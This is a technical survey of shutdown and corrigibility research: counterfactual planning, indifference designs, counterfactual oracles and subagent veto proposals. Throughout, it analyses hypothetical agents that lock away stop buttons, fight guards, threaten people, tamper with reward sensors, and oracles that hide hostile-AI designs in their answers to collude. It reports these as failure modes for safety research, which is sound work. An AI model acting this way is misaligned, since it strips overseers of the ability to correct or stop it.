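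Such an agent's response to a change of goal depends on what it assumes about its later actions. If it expects its later self to follow the new goal, it will try to prevent the change. In the greenhouse, it foresees that it will abandon the tomatoes at noon. If this would leave a crop of 50 kilos, it does better to talk the owners out of the switch and get 95. An agent that plans as if it will still pursue tomatoes in the afternoon expects 100 kilos from tending them and 95 from talking to the owners, so it tends the tomatoes. Once its goal changes, it plans for lettuces in the same way.

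Everitt and colleagues compare the two agents in a grid world where an agent earns points for moving objects to a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

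- An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
- An agent that foresees its change of goal avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that ignores the coming change neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds.

Before the switch, the agent that ignores the change and the compensated agent both maximise V\*(R), so they make the same choices. The agent that ignores the change has no correction to delete or inflate, which is a clear advantage. But it has to plan for a future that it may know won't happen, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this may limit how people can train it. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues would choose between the two agents according to whether that protection matters more than people's ability to change the goal.

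The result assumes that the reward function scores states of the world, not which reward function the agent has, and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if, for example, people can read the function. The agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Holtman's agent that built a device to detect R_S in its own program exploited the same kind of failure.

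Neither the compensated agent nor the one that ignores the change prepares for its next goal. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can prepare, because it treats what people tell it as evidence about a goal it already has. If it suspected that the owners would want lettuces, it might prepare some beds in the morning. But it may disregard a correction that it judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also note that its incentive to learn more could lead it to interrogate people by force.

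Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns its goal through an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever change that process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that outputs whatever reward function they have installed, and the agent has no reason to stop them. The researchers draw this conclusion from causal diagrams and leave it to later work to turn the design into practical algorithms and test them.

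## Counterfactual planning: choosing actions in a deliberately altered world model

An agent that plans as if its goal will never change needs no compensation, but its designers still have to make it plan that way while it learns about a world in which people do change its goal. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes putting the false assumption into the model the agent plans with. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, refers to hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem-solving.) At every step, the agent does four things:

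1. It updates its model of the real world from what it has observed.
2. It uses that model to build a planning world model, which its designers have made wrong in some chosen respect.
3. It works out which action would earn the most reward in the planning world.
4. It performs that action in reality.

In the simplest design, the planning world ends after a fixed number of steps, although the real agent runs indefinitely. If the limit is 50 steps, the agent won't build a machine that takes 60 steps to make up for the resources used to build it. Overseers then have only short plans to interpret, and mistakes in how the reward function scores the distant future do less harm.

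The agent can keep its learned model as accurate as possible. This avoids Armstrong's objection to changing an AI's probabilities, that the AI might discover people had tampered with its beliefs.

### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman specifies each agent with a pair of diagrams. Each node holds something observable, an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps determine the second, and a label above a node gives the rule that sets its value. In his introductory example, two nodes hold the numbers on a green die and a red die, and arrows lead from both to a third node that holds their sum. A computer could simulate the game by filling in the nodes in order. To define a counterfactual game, he copies the diagram and changes the red die's rule so that it always shows six. With the same throw of the green die, the altered game gives a higher sum than the original in five cases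 out of six.

Diagrams of agents also need square decision nodes for the agent's choices and diamond nodes for its rewards. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

The *learning world* diagram shows the agent in its real surroundings. At each step, the state of the world and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent adds what it has observed to a record. The *planning world* diagram starts from the current state and uses the rule the agent has learned from this record to predict what happens next. In the learning world, the agent takes the action that is best in the planning world. The agent is a factual planner if the planning world is as accurate as the agent can make it, and a counterfactual planner if the designers have altered it.

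Holtman first tried to draw his 2020 agent with a single diagram. A compensation term made the agent safer, but the diagram was the same with or without that term, as Holtman acknowledged at the time. He later used two diagrams instead.

### The stop button

For the stop button, Holtman adds a node to each step of the learning world to hold the agent's operating mode. While the mode is "go", the agent does whatever is best in the planning world. When somebody presses the button, the mode changes permanently to "stop" and the agent does nothing, although designers could substitute a prepared shutdown routine. The planning world has no such nodes. People there can press the button, and the agent may correctly predict when they will, but a press doesn't affect what the agent can do.

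Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips per step for ten steps, and people will press the stop button after the fourth. The agent could use its first step to lock the button away. A factual planner expects 40 clips if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it locks the button away, so it chooses to lock it away. A counterfactual planner plans as if it will run for all ten steps, so it expects 100 clips if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it locks the button away. It therefore leaves the button alone, and it stops when people press it.

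Like the counterfactual planner, the agent whose shutdown signal sometimes fails plans as though every press will fail, so the two do equally well on the earlier tests. The counterfactual planner has no use for the mechanical arm, but it accepts the businessperson's bet and writes the construction software that ignores the button. Holtman concedes that any subagents the planner builds would probably lack its safety mechanisms, and that nobody has solved the general problem of stopping such subagents.

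The design removes what Holtman calls the direct incentive to control the button, but some indirect incentives remain because the planning world contains models of people, whose reactions can affect how many paperclips the agent makes. In his example, the agent considers threatening to kill everybody unless they help it, and people are more likely to give in if they can't reach the button. Suppose their help would add 50 clips, and they give in one time in ten if they can reach the button and nine times in ten if they can't. If a failed threat loses the agent nothing, threatening them is worth 100 + 5 = 105 clips, while locking the button away before threatening them is worth 90 + 45 = 135. The agent therefore locks the button away, even though it expects no harm from a press. If it expected people always to reach the button first, it would have no reason to try locking it away, so Holtman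 advises overseers to watch for such attempts.

### The input terminal

Holtman applies the same method to changes of goal. In his example, an agent's owners want it to make people happy, and they begin by rewarding it for the number of people who are smiling. When the agent finds a loophole, they send it a new reward function that doesn't count people on smile-inducing drugs. They make the change through an input terminal, which continuously sends the current reward function to the agent's computer.

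The learning world for this agent splits the state of the world at each step into two nodes, one for the signal from the terminal and one for everything else, including the physical terminal. The factual planning diagram has an arrow from each step's signal to that step's reward. The agent's actions can affect later signals, so a route runs from an action, through a signal, to a reward. Holtman calls this route a path to value, and it gives the agent a reason to control the terminal.

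He removes the path by moving the starting points of the arrows so that the signal the agent is receiving now determines the reward at every step. The agent's actions can still change later signals, but no arrow leads from those signals to a reward.

Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a node if replacing the node's rule with any other rule would not change the agent's expected total reward. This always holds if no route from a decision to a reward passes through the node, so designers can make an agent indifferent to something by deleting or redirecting all such routes. Deleting all the rewards would also work, but then the agent would have no goal. The difficulty is cutting the right routes while keeping the agent useful.

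In Holtman's example, a paperclip agent can make 10 clips or load a reward function that returns 10^10000 whatever happens. The version below uses smaller numbers and adds an ordinary correction by the owners. The agent plans for two steps, and after the first, its owners will switch it to a reward function that counts only staples. It can make 4 staples per step.

| What the agent does in the first step | Factual planner expects | Counterfactual planner expects |
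|---|---|---|
| Makes 10 clips | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Makes 8 clips and persuades the owners not to switch | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Loads a function that gives 1,000,000 per step | 0 + 1,000,000 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Fights guards to load that function, with a 1% chance of success | about 10,000 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The factual planner loads the new function, and if guards protect the terminal, it fights them. If it couldn't load a function of its own, it would still spend effort persuading the owners. The counterfactual planner makes 10 clips. When the staple function arrives, the planner builds a new planning world in which that function scores every step, and it makes 4 staples.

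This agent takes exactly the same actions as Holtman's 2020 agent, which used a compensation term, so the new method doesn't make the agent safer. It does make the reason for the agent's behaviour easier to check, because an engineer can trace the arrows in a causal diagram. Holtman needed dense proofs to establish the earlier agent's safety properties.

The agent also keeps the earlier agent's faults, such as building a petrol line it will never use. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know the grants don't work. He points out that project teams in large companies often leave cancellation out of their planning, so they don't spend resources lobbying to keep the project alive. The comparison shows why the blindness is useful, but the design gives the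 agent no reason to warn anyone about the waste, as a civil servant could warn a minister.

The agent still lobbies in the second version of Holtman's car factory, because the people in its planning world have no working terminal and so attack the factory.

### Halting the agent before it becomes too powerful

A stop button works only if people notice a problem in time, so the agent with the stop button also has two interlocks that halt it automatically. The first does so after a fixed number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act. The second does so when *U*_p, the total reward the agent expects from its best plan in the planning world, exceeds a limit, *U*_max.

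Holtman intends the limit on *U*_p as a safeguard against an intelligence explosion, in which an agent improves itself faster than people can respond. He follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell in treating the ability to achieve goals as a measure of power, whether it comes from intelligence, resources or something else. Suppose *U*_p is normally about 1,000 clips and the designers set the limit at 5,000. If the agent finds a plan worth 50,000, it halts before taking the plan's first step. The limit gives the agent no reason to choose plans worth just under 5,000 instead, because its planning world has no limit.

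The interlock doesn't stop harmful plans with only moderate expected gains. In the coercion example, ordinary work is worth 100 clips and the threat is worth 135, so a limit of five times the normal value would not stop the threat. The interlock also gives only partial protection against subagents. *U*_p includes what a subagent would achieve for the agent, so the agent may halt before it finishes building one. If *U*_p passes the limit only after the subagent has started, the agent halts but the subagent keeps running.

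### Where the planning world and reality differ

An action that is best in the planning world can be harmful in reality because the real agent may stop halfway through its plan. One critic of the method imagined a plan that starts by releasing a dozen dangerous technologies, which the agent expects to keep under control. If an interlock then halts the agent, nobody is controlling them. In the planning world the agent never stops and this harm never happens, so the agent ignores it when choosing a plan, even if there is a penalty for causing it.

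The learned model can also be wrong about the real world, so an action that looks harmless may damage an interlock. Agents that learn by trying random actions could damage one by accident. Holtman says no available technique can reduce these risks to zero, and he recommends several independent safety mechanisms so that a single failure does not cause a disaster.

Even with an accurate model, the agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to the terminal itself, which it might take apart for scrap metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent a steady supply of parts nearby. People have to make these arrangements in the real world and then rely on the agent to learn about them and include them in its planning world.

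The agent could also tamper with its own computer. If its reward depends on a signal from a sensor that counts paperclips, it can change the sensor or the computer's record of the count. Holtman limits the gain from tampering by capping the number of clips that count per step. He also puts alarms around the computer and the sensor, and setting them off incurs a penalty of, say, 200 times the maximum gain. Even with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, the agent would expect a net loss about equal to that gain. The cap also affects the limit on power, because *U*_p can't exceed the total that the cap allows. The designers have to set *U*_max below that total, or the interlock will never halt the agent.

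Designers can also use the difference between the planning world and the real one to set a trap. Holtman suggests a "honeypot" button that gives the agent more reward than any other tampering could, but halts it in reality. The planning world doesn't include the halt, so an agent that has found a way past the alarms has a reason to press this button first.

He also considers editing the planning world directly, if its contents are readable. Designers could remove some of people's weapons from it so that the agent would not prepare for them. They could instead make people stronger there, so that the agent doesn't expect to win a fight, but Holtman warns that this may make the agent with the terminal more dangerous. This is probably because the stronger the attackers in the imagined attack on the car factory, the more the agent would gain by postponing the order that provokes them.

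### Which part of the model is the button?

One forum reader objected that designers would have to find the part of the learned model that represents the agent being turned off, and that a system that keeps learning might reinvent that part after they deleted it. Holtman's designs mostly avoid this problem because the designers write the outline of the planning world by hand. The outline specifies that the agent keeps choosing actions at every step, and the learning system supplies only the rule for how the world responds. The designers need to read the real button's signal, but they don't need to find the button among the agent's learned concepts.

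The outline can still fail if the learned rule ignores the actions it receives. The agent's computer is part of the world, so the learned model may include a copy of it. Holtman describes a rule that predicts each next state from what this copy would do, not from the action chosen in the planning world. This rule could fit past observations perfectly, because the real computer produced all the recorded actions.

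An agent with this rule couldn't plan, because its choices would have no effect. A partial error could be more dangerous. Suppose the rule uses the chosen action except when the modelled computer has received a stop signal. Pressing the button would then reduce paperclip production in the planning world too, and the agent would again have a reason to guard the button.

Holtman expects that a preference for simpler rules, especially when combined with random actions, will prevent most such errors. Random actions let the learning system observe what happens when the agent does something its planner would not have chosen. But they could also damage the agent's interlocks, so designers have to balance the two risks.

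The method suits systems with separate parts for learning, planning and scoring. All of Holtman's agents are model-based, meaning they plan with an explicit model of the world. He thinks designers could easily add the stop button to agents without such a model, but he warns that, for counterfactual planners in general, training an agent to copy the right actions could take impractically long. A single trained network may have no separate planning model to edit, so its designers might have to find its representation of the button after all.

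### Criticism and later use

A common objection to such designs is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that its safety mechanisms reduce its reward, and would remove them. Holtman replies that this confuses the agent in the planning world with the one in the real world. Only the planning agent maximises the paperclip reward, and its world has no interlocks to remove. The real agent just carries out the planning agent's choices. He adds that any behaviour counts as rational under a reward function that gives a point for exactly that behaviour.

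This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone would give an agent a motive to remove its safety mechanisms. However, it depends on people having built the agent to the specification. Like the other indifferent agents, this one also has no reason to protect those mechanisms.

*Corrigibility Transformation* makes a different criticism of the 2020 agent, contending that Holtman's compensation has problems when the world model includes the agent or its shutdown signals. The criticism applies at least partly to counterfactual planning too, because a world model that includes the agent's computer can cause the errors described above.

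*Corrigibility Transformation* instead lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, but scores every action as if the agent had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, which is worth 10 if it refuses shutdown requests and 5 if it accepts them. Taking a detour to disable the requests is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting requests scores 10.1, going straight and refusing them scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1. Like Holtman's agent, this robot judges its actions by what would happen if people couldn't stop it, but it only has to predict that result and doesn't need to plan with an explicit model.

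Holtman (2021) presents the idea to a policy audience in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, suggesting that regulators could require powerful AI systems that operate in markets to use a "specifically incorrect world model". He calls this option promising but unfashionable among machine-learning researchers, and advises people in policy debates not to assume that something is impossible just because researchers are not working on it.

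The idea has not become widely used. Holtman later said in a forum comment that he couldn't entirely blame people for neglecting his mathematically dense 2019 paper, but was more upset about the reception of two follow-up papers he had written to be more accessible. Biyani and colleagues still cite his 2020 paper among the proposals for removing an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, but the language models they tested are not counterfactual planners, so their results don't show whether the method works.

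## Predictors rewarded only when their answer is never read

Holtman's planner acts on a false assumption because its designers write that assumption into its planning world. Designers can get the same behaviour from an agent with an accurate model by changing only its reward. This effect, called effective disbelief, makes an indifferent agent accept losing bets on its button, but it can be useful in a system that only answers questions.

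### Acting as if an event were impossible

The agent that bets a million dollars on a coin to win a cent gets a constant reward, *c*, if an unriggable event Z happens and its ordinary reward if Z doesn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove in their Theorem 13 that it makes the same choices as an agent that believes Z is impossible. The believer excludes every history in which Z happens, rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, and expects a reward of V(π) from a policy π. The agent with the constant reward expects *a*V(π) + *b*, where *a* is positive and neither *a* nor *b* depends on the policy. The policy with the highest V(π) is therefore best for both agents. The size of *c* makes no difference unless the agent can influence Z.

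The two agents differ if Z happens, because the one that thought Z impossible has no sensible way to continue. Armstrong illustrates the advantage of true beliefs with a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. Extremely rarely, the random motion of the molecules overwrites the signal with random digits, which he calls a thermodynamic miracle. One AI gets a constant utility in every world without such a miracle. People send a particular code of 100 binary digits to a second AI at the far end of the wire, which will wake up if it receives that code and erase itself if it receives anything else.

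The first AI knows that the second will almost certainly wake up. But its actions affect its utility only in worlds with a miracle, where the code consists of random digits and has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being right, so it plans as though the second AI will never wake up. When the code arrives intact, the only world left that matters to the first AI is one in which the gas replaced the code with an identical code. That world contains a working second AI, so planning for it makes the first AI adjust to what has really happened. Armstrong calls the trick "false thermodynamic miracles" because people know that there was no miracle.

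He also requires that the AI be unable to cause a miracle and that designers consider how people would react to a real one, since the AI will plan for those reactions. Taylor found the same difficulty with people whose shutdown button jams.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example in which investors and customers respond to a forecast of a company's profit. If the company would have made 6 with no forecast, and the oracle publishes a forecast of *x*, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*. A forecast of 6 therefore produces a profit of 7.8. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose 10.5.

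Sometimes more than one forecast can come true. Suppose another company will make either 4 or 8, with equal probability, if the oracle forecasts 6. If the oracle forecasts zero, lenders withdraw, and the company closes and makes exactly zero. If the oracle's penalty is the square of its error, its expected penalty is 4 for forecasting 6 and nothing for forecasting zero, so it forecasts zero and the company closes.

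Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it, so influence alone is not a problem. But many different reports may be self-consistent, and the oracle then chooses what happens by choosing among them. Heitzig proposes oracles that report sets of values. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead remove the reward for influence. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which would then collect the maximum reward.

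### Scoring only the unread answers

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask for the value of some quantity F, and the oracle answers with a number, *o*.
2. A chance event decides whether to erase the answer. This erasure event, E, has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits until it can observe F, and scores the oracle.

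The reward is R = I_E × S(F, *o*), where I_E is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is highest when *o* is the average value of F. One such rule is −(F − *o*)², whose expected value is minus the variance of F, minus the square of the gap between *o* and the average. If nobody reads the answer, it can't affect F, so the oracle can improve its score only by closing the gap. It therefore reports E[F | E], the average value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This is effective disbelief with "people read the answer" as Z and *c* = 0.

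With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle no longer has a reason to close the fragile company:

| Forecast | Expected reward if scored after publication | Expected reward if scored only after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

If a forecast of zero is erased, the lenders never see it, so the company still makes 4 or 8 and the oracle's squared error averages 40. The oracle also gains nothing by writing a message that persuades people to release it, since its reward is already fixed at 0 by the time they read the message.

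Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, only on episodes in which its forecast was erased unread. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained wrong. The design should produce this result, because a forecast that is perfect for the unread case falls short by 30% of the company's original profit once it is published. This gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, a reader who knows how strongly the market reacts can correct the published forecast from 6 to 7.8, but other readers can't.

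The design also works without a reward function. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a system that predicts the next observation in a sequence. Each erasure adds a special marker to the sequence, and the system always predicts as though the marker were present. Comparing this prediction with one made without the marker shows how far publication could move the result. For the company that would have made 6, the prediction would be 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it.

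The squared-error rule fails when people ask both which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, because the oracle could name an impossible outcome, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore use a rule that gives a higher score for naming a more likely outcome. In one version, naming an outcome with probability *p* earns an expected score of *p*², so an oracle choosing between outcomes with probabilities of 60% and 40% has an expected score of 0.36 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

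### Erasure as a way to choose training examples

The probability of erasure hardly matters for an ideal reward-maximiser, because the same answer is best at any probability above zero, but it matters a great deal for a system that still has to learn. An oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers will have them after about 10,000 questions if the chance of erasure is 10%, and after about a million if it is 0.1%. People lose about 1,000 answers in both cases, but at the lower rate they read far more answers from a partly trained system. Once the oracle is accurate, the lower rate wastes fewer answers, but the oracle takes longer to adapt when the world changes. Designers could start with a high rate and reduce it.

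The design must also specify how a learner treats its unscored answers. If they count as 0, which is the best possible score under the squared-error rule, a system that learned from every episode would get a perfect score for almost every answer. The right forecast would still have the best average score, but the difference would be small and noisy. The network in the experiment avoided this problem because it got no feedback from published answers.

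Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure just means that the trainers have selected the episode for training. The correct answer must come from a process that the oracle's own answer can't affect. The system must also keep learning while people use it, and the trainers must select episodes at random, after the system has answered.

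This differs in timing from the usual practice of training on a fixed set of examples and then releasing the system. Any question may become a training example, and the system can't tell which ones will, so a system that does well on the selected questions must also do well on the others. Dai takes this argument from Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses it.

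This also helps with a problem raised in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Training might produce a system that predicts the world as it will develop, or one that predicts the world as it would develop without its prediction. If no training example involved a published prediction, the two would look the same. Random erasure can separate them. A system that predicts the real world would predict 10.5 for the company that makes 6, and its squared error would be about 20 whenever its prediction was erased.

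### Questions that suit the design

People can only ask questions that the automatic system can score after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment works. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, because otherwise the oracle has no incentive to get the answer right in the cases that people read. *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask an oracle, also requires entrants to say how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the reward by its end.

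The design suits predicting what people would find out by doing some work themselves. If a team asks what it would conclude after a month's study, and the erasure rate is 1%, it has to do the study about once for every hundred such questions. The design also suits warnings. If the oracle predicts a fire on the assumption that nobody reads the prediction, people can read it and prevent the fire. In a variant by Holtman, erasures happen only in the planning world, so no answers are actually lost.

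The design requires that people not put the same question to another oracle after an erasure. Suppose they do so in the example of the company that would make 6. The second oracle reports 6, people probably read it, and the profit rises to 7.8. The first oracle predicts this and reports about 7.8. With a third oracle in reserve, the second reports about 7.8 and the first about 8.9. As the number of reserve oracles grows, the first report approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

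Some answers, such as which research project to fund, can only be judged after people act on them. For these cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People could fund its choice alongside a random project and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. But because people always read its answers, the oracle can still make a prediction come true by announcing it.

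### Cooperation through the answers

Restrictions that work for one oracle can fail when people use several together. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, the answer takes ten bits, and people might split it between two low-bandwidth oracles limited to five bits each. If nobody can check the halves separately, the two oracles can compose a harmful ten-bit message.

Two counterfactual oracles can cooperate even though neither gains anything from its own published answer. Suppose they run at the same time, each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased, and each oracle hides the design for a hostile AI in the least significant digits of a long answer. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people read the second's 99 times in 100. If they build the AI, it can make the first oracle's forecast come true, which cuts that oracle's expected loss after an erasure from 4 to about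 0.04. The first oracle's hidden design does the same for the second. About 98% of the time people read both answers, so they may build a hostile AI from which neither oracle gains.

The exchange is easiest between oracles that treat their decisions as linked. An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer has no reason to start the exchange, because nobody reads its design in the cases where it gets a score. But it may join if it can predict that the other oracle has committed to taking part and that the resulting AI will reward only answers that contain a design.

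Erasing every answer with a single random draw prevents two oracles from influencing each other's scores through their answers, since neither is scored when people have read the other's answer. This works only if the oracles' operators share the draw. Two companies that use separate draws would each train an oracle in a world where the other's forecasts are public.

An AI that doesn't exist yet could also make such an offer. Suppose an oracle forecasts two days ahead and a hostile AI will take over tomorrow. After an erasure, that AI could reward the oracle for having written a message that would have led people to build the AI sooner, had they read it. The AI would have to be willing to reward the oracle even though the unread message didn't help it. Shorter forecasts give the AI less time to take control and deliver the reward, and operators could agree on a date that no forecast may go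 past.

### Interfering with the erasure or the score

The oracle's expected reward is P(E) × E[S | E], so Theorem 13 no longer applies if the oracle can change P(E). Under the squared-error rule, it could raise its expected reward by making erasure less likely, because it gets 0 when people read its answer and expects a loss when they don't. If all its scores were positive, it could do so by making erasure more likely. Even if the oracle can only predict the erasure, it has no reason to be accurate when it knows people will read its answer, since it then gets 0 whatever it says. The draw should therefore come after the answer and from a source that the oracle can neither predict nor influence.

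The oracle might also tamper with the scoring system, though Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it can't. In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, and that even if it is hard to hack, people would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Christiano replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't reward such hacking, so the question is what goals the trained system ends up with.

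Dai at first thought the objection would not apply to a system that tried to minimise its true error instead of the error the machine computes. He then noticed that such a system could also reduce its true error by breaking out and changing the outcome it had predicted. Trainers would need a system that ignores any influence it has on that outcome, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". The system would also have to care only about the current question, since otherwise it could use the answers people read to improve its later scores. For reasons like these, Dai considers it wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as "both safe and useful".

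### Comparison with the shutdown designs

The counterfactual oracle does better than an agent with an indifferent shutdown button, largely because it can do so little. Armstrong's 2019 post treats the two as cases of one rule, in which the AI ignores its influence through a particular route. That route is people reading the answer for the oracle and the state of the button for the agent. The agent can still affect the world in other ways, so it can build an arm that presses the button after a coin lands tails. The oracle's only action is an answer that nobody reads before the draw, so it can't arrange for erasures to coincide with easy questions or sign a contract with a businessperson who knows the true odds.

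The predictor falsely assumes that nobody will read its answer, but its users also want a prediction for that case, and erasures make the case happen often enough to check. By contrast, nobody wants a construction agent to plan as if its machines will never have to stop. If people react badly to an erasure, for instance by asking another oracle, the operators can forbid that reaction in advance, which is easier than telling frightened people how to behave when a shutdown button fails.

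The oracle's advantage shrinks as its answers become more like actions. Suppose people ask it to write the software for the construction machines and, when an answer is erased, score the program by how quickly it finishes a simulated building. If the simulation never includes a shutdown order, the oracle has no reason to make the program obey one, and people will install the program most of the time.

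## Two subagents that must agree

The construction agent neglects its ability to stop because the compensation term cancels U_S when the agent chooses its first action. In the forum post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) keep U_S active from the start by giving it to a separate subagent. They aim to overcome the obstacles that Soares and colleagues found, using nearly the same three-step model, but don't claim to solve the whole shutdown problem.

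### The veto and the two assumptions

The agent has two parts, called subagents, each with its own utility function. The task subagent has U_N and the shutdown subagent has U_S. At each step, both must agree on what the agent does. If either refuses, the agent takes a default action that its designers chose in advance.

The subagents also judge plans under different assumptions about the button. The task subagent prefers plans with higher E[U_N | do(unpressed), observations], and the shutdown subagent prefers plans with higher E[U_S | do(pressed), observations]. The "do" means that the button's state is set from outside, as in Taylor's causal indifference.

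Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents are ideal reasoners who can make binding contracts, and that the default is not the best outcome for either. They don't specify how the subagents choose among several plans that both prefer to the default.

In the construction example, suppose the default is to leave the site as it stands, with loads hanging from the cranes. The default scores 0 under both functions, and an orderly shutdown scores 1 under U_S.

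| Plan | Task subagent (button up) | Shutdown subagent (button down) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the site as it stands | 0 | 0 | the default |
| Shut down at once, whatever the button shows | 0 | 1 | the task subagent gains nothing |
| Write obedient software, work, and stop if pressed | 10 | 1 | both accept |
| Write software that ignores the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | the shutdown subagent vetoes it |
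| Guard the button, then do as in the third plan | 9 | 1 | no better than the third plan for either |

The third plan amounts to a bet. The task subagent lets the shutdown subagent decide what happens after a press, and in return it decides what happens without one. Each gives up control only in a case that its own calculation leaves out, so each expects to lose nothing by the bet. According to one reply in the discussion, they will therefore make this bet first, and will agree to a later deal only if both expect to gain from it with the bet already in place.

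Guarding the button lowers the task subagent's score by 1 and gains it nothing, because in its model the button stays up anyway. Forcing a press doesn't help the shutdown subagent either. But the shutdown subagent loses 1,001 if the machines can't stop, and no compensation term increases to offset that loss.

A causally indifferent agent adds the two scores together and also chooses the obedient software. But if ignoring the button made the project worth 2,000, the sum would be 1,000 for the disobedient software and 11 for the obedient software, and the agent would switch. The veto is stricter, because the shutdown subagent would still reject the disobedient software.

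The design also favours the machine that switches from petrol to electric cars when the button is pressed. Holtman's agent with *f*_c prefers a machine that ignores the button, because it imagines the button going down while its goal stays the same. In the task subagent's model, the button stays up, so both machines make petrol cars for all 25 steps and earn 50. The shutdown subagent breaks the tie in favour of the machine that switches.

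### Bargaining without the intervention

A veto alone would not stop the agent from manipulating the button. If both subagents used the true probabilities, and the button had a 50% chance of being pressed, they could agree to have it pressed exactly when the coin from the earlier example lands tails. Shutdown would be as likely as before, so the shutdown subagent would lose nothing, and the task subagent would gain in the same way the 2015 agent gains from its mechanical arm. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes this kind of deal in agents with incomplete preferences, meaning agents that have no preference either way between some outcomes.

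A critic of the proposal thought that it had the same fault, and gave an example with three equally likely scenarios. Somebody presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both outcomes score 0 for each subagent. In the third, the agent gets control of the button, and the outcome scores 6 for the task subagent and −6 for the shutdown subagent. If the subagents agree to leave the button unpressed in the third scenario instead of pressing it, the task subagent's average over the unpressed cases rises from 0 to 3, and the shutdown subagent's average over the pressed cases rises from −3 to 0. Both would therefore want the agent to use its control to keep the button unpressed.

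This calculation conditions on the state of the button, which the critic accepted when somebody pointed it out. If the button is instead set from outside, each subagent averages over all three scenarios. The task subagent then expects 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2, whatever they agree to do with the button.

Little formal work on the design has followed. The closest is *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024), which tried to supply the missing rule for choosing among plans. Nash bargaining picks the option with the highest product of the two parties' utilities. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, one of which is that rescaling a party's utility function does not change the result.

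A.H. gives the shutdown subagent a score of 0 if the agent keeps working after a press. This makes the product 0, so the agent always obeys, provided U_N gives shutting down a score above 0. But the agent still cares whether anyone presses the button. Suppose U_N is 0.8 for working and 0.2 for shutting down, and U_S is 1 for shutting down after a press and 0.5 if there is no press. The product is 0.2 with a press and 0.4 without one. At even odds the agent expects 0.3, so it will guard the button even if this cuts the value of working to 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35. If U_S without a press is 0.1 instead, the agent wants a press. It is indifferent only if that score is 0.25, so the designers again have to find one exact score.

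A.H. doesn't present this as a refutation, since the calculation leaves out the two counterfactual assumptions, which Wentworth replied are the main missing piece. His reply fits the construction example. Applying Nash's rule to each subagent's gain over the default, under its own assumption, gives a product of 10 for the third plan, 9 for guarding the button and 0 for shutting down at once. But one example is far from a proof, and this one was chosen so that the subagents have almost nothing to disagree about.

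### Choosing the default and dividing the gains

Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default the first and most important of the new problems their design creates. Doing nothing is the obvious default, but if it is already the best result under U_S, the shutdown subagent has no reason to agree to anything else. In the example, an idle site would score 1, the same as an orderly shutdown. Even a one-in-a-million risk that the machines fail to stop would lower the shutdown subagent's score by about 0.001, so the subagent would veto all work.

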